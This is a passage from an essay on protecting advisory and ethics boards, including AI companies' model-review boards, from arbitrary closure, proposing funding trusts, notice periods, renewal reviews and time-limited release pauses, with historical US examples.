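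The board had at least finished its main work. The department's Cyber Safety Review Board lost its members under the same order while it was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. The newly elected Trump administration had every right to pick its own advisers, but that was a weak reason to interrupt an investigation that mattered to both parties. The administration used the same right again when it removed all the members of the vaccine committee, ACIP.

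### Safeguards for each kind of failure

The best protection depends on why a board is likely to close.

| Cause | Example | Safeguard | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed member | Google's council | Criteria published before names; a route for objections | Satisfy people who reject a whole viewpoint |
| Divided appointers | Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | Several appointers with their own seats and deadlines | Stop members from voting in blocs |
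| Expiry or neglect | Ethics Advisory Board | Fixed funding; members who can call their own meetings | Make an idle board useful |
| New leadership | Twitter and Homeland Security boards | A notice period and a final public report | Force new leaders to listen |

If a company published its shortlist and invited objections, candidates could face a campaign against them over a seat they might never get. After reading what happened to James, many would refuse to apply. It would be better to show the shortlist in confidence to the other candidates and a few representatives elected by staff. They could object in writing on grounds listed in the charter, and someone outside management would decide based on the evidence, not the number of objectors. Names may leak, and at Google they probably would have, but the company could then point to a process that was already under way.

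A member who has passed this stage should keep the seat for the full term unless new facts come out. Otherwise each controversy would reopen the same argument.

Fixed funding is cheap for a large company. Three years of funding at the level DeepMind Health's reviewers had would cost £150,000. The company could pay the whole sum at the start to an independent trustee, as Meta did on a far larger scale for its Oversight Board. Then management couldn't cut the board's funding after a hostile report, and a quarrel among the appointers wouldn't leave it without money. The members should also be able to call a meeting themselves, because a sponsor can end a board in practice by never convening it.

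A 90-day notice period would give members time to finish their work. They would keep their pay and their access to the company during that time, then publish a final report on what they had advised, what the company did about it and what remained unresolved. The company could remove trade secrets from the report but not criticism. If one member leaked confidential material, the company could suspend that person's access immediately without closing the board. New owners might break these promises, but doing so would breach a written contract.

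### A board that nobody can close

All these protections would also help a bad board to survive. Some boards run out of things to say, or have members who rarely turn up. Besides paying its fees, the company could keep citing such a board to journalists and lawmakers as proof that it takes outside advice, even if the board had given none for five years. O'Brien and Lerman quote the researcher Ben Wagner, who calls this practice "ethics-washing".

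Congress had a similar worry about federal advisory committees. Under the 1972 act that governs them, most expire after two years unless the government renews them. This clears away committees nobody needs, but it also lets an administration end an inconvenient one by not renewing it.

A three-year term with a review in the last year would be a reasonable compromise for an AI company's board. The reviewer, who should not be a manager or a member, would look at attendance, the quality of the advice and the company's answers. The governing board would then have to renew, change or close the advisory board, and publish its reasons. If the governing board did nothing, the advisory board would continue for another year. Closing it early would require a vote of the governing board as well as the 90 days' notice. Members should also be free to recommend closing the advisory board, which would be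 a very credible sign that it had become useless.

### Decisions still pending when a board lapses

If a board only gives advice, the company's work can continue after the board closes. The board's unanswered recommendations still need replies, and its final report should list any questions the members were still examining. Someone has to take over an unfinished investigation, so the charter should name an outside body to receive the files.

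A board's closure is harder to plan for if the charter requires the board to review a model before release. If nothing can be released without a review, and the board closes while a model is waiting, the company is stuck, possibly for years, as the scientists who wanted to study in vitro fertilisation were. But if a release may go ahead when there is no board, management can avoid an awkward review by closing the board the week before.

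What happens by default without a board should work against whoever has the power to close it. An AI company usually wants to release its models, so releases should pause when there is no board, which gives management a reason to keep one. In the 1980s, by contrast, a pause spared the health department a controversial decision, so it had little reason to appoint a new board.

The pause should have a time limit, such as 30 days. After that, the review could pass to a substitute named in the charter, such as an outside evaluator or a safety committee of the governing board. The substitute would have to publish its decision. During the pause, the company could release urgent security fixes, and earlier approvals would remain valid under their original conditions.

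A board can also reduce the damage in advance by approving routine cases as a group. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board approved a study of fetoscopy, a way of taking a small blood sample from a fetus. It also recommended that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare approve later fetoscopy studies without sending them back to the board, if they met all the regulations except the few provisions it had waived, according to the department's *Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (1979). An AI company's board could do the same for small updates that stay within limits it has already reviewed. Then only the new and risky models would have to wait for a replacement board.
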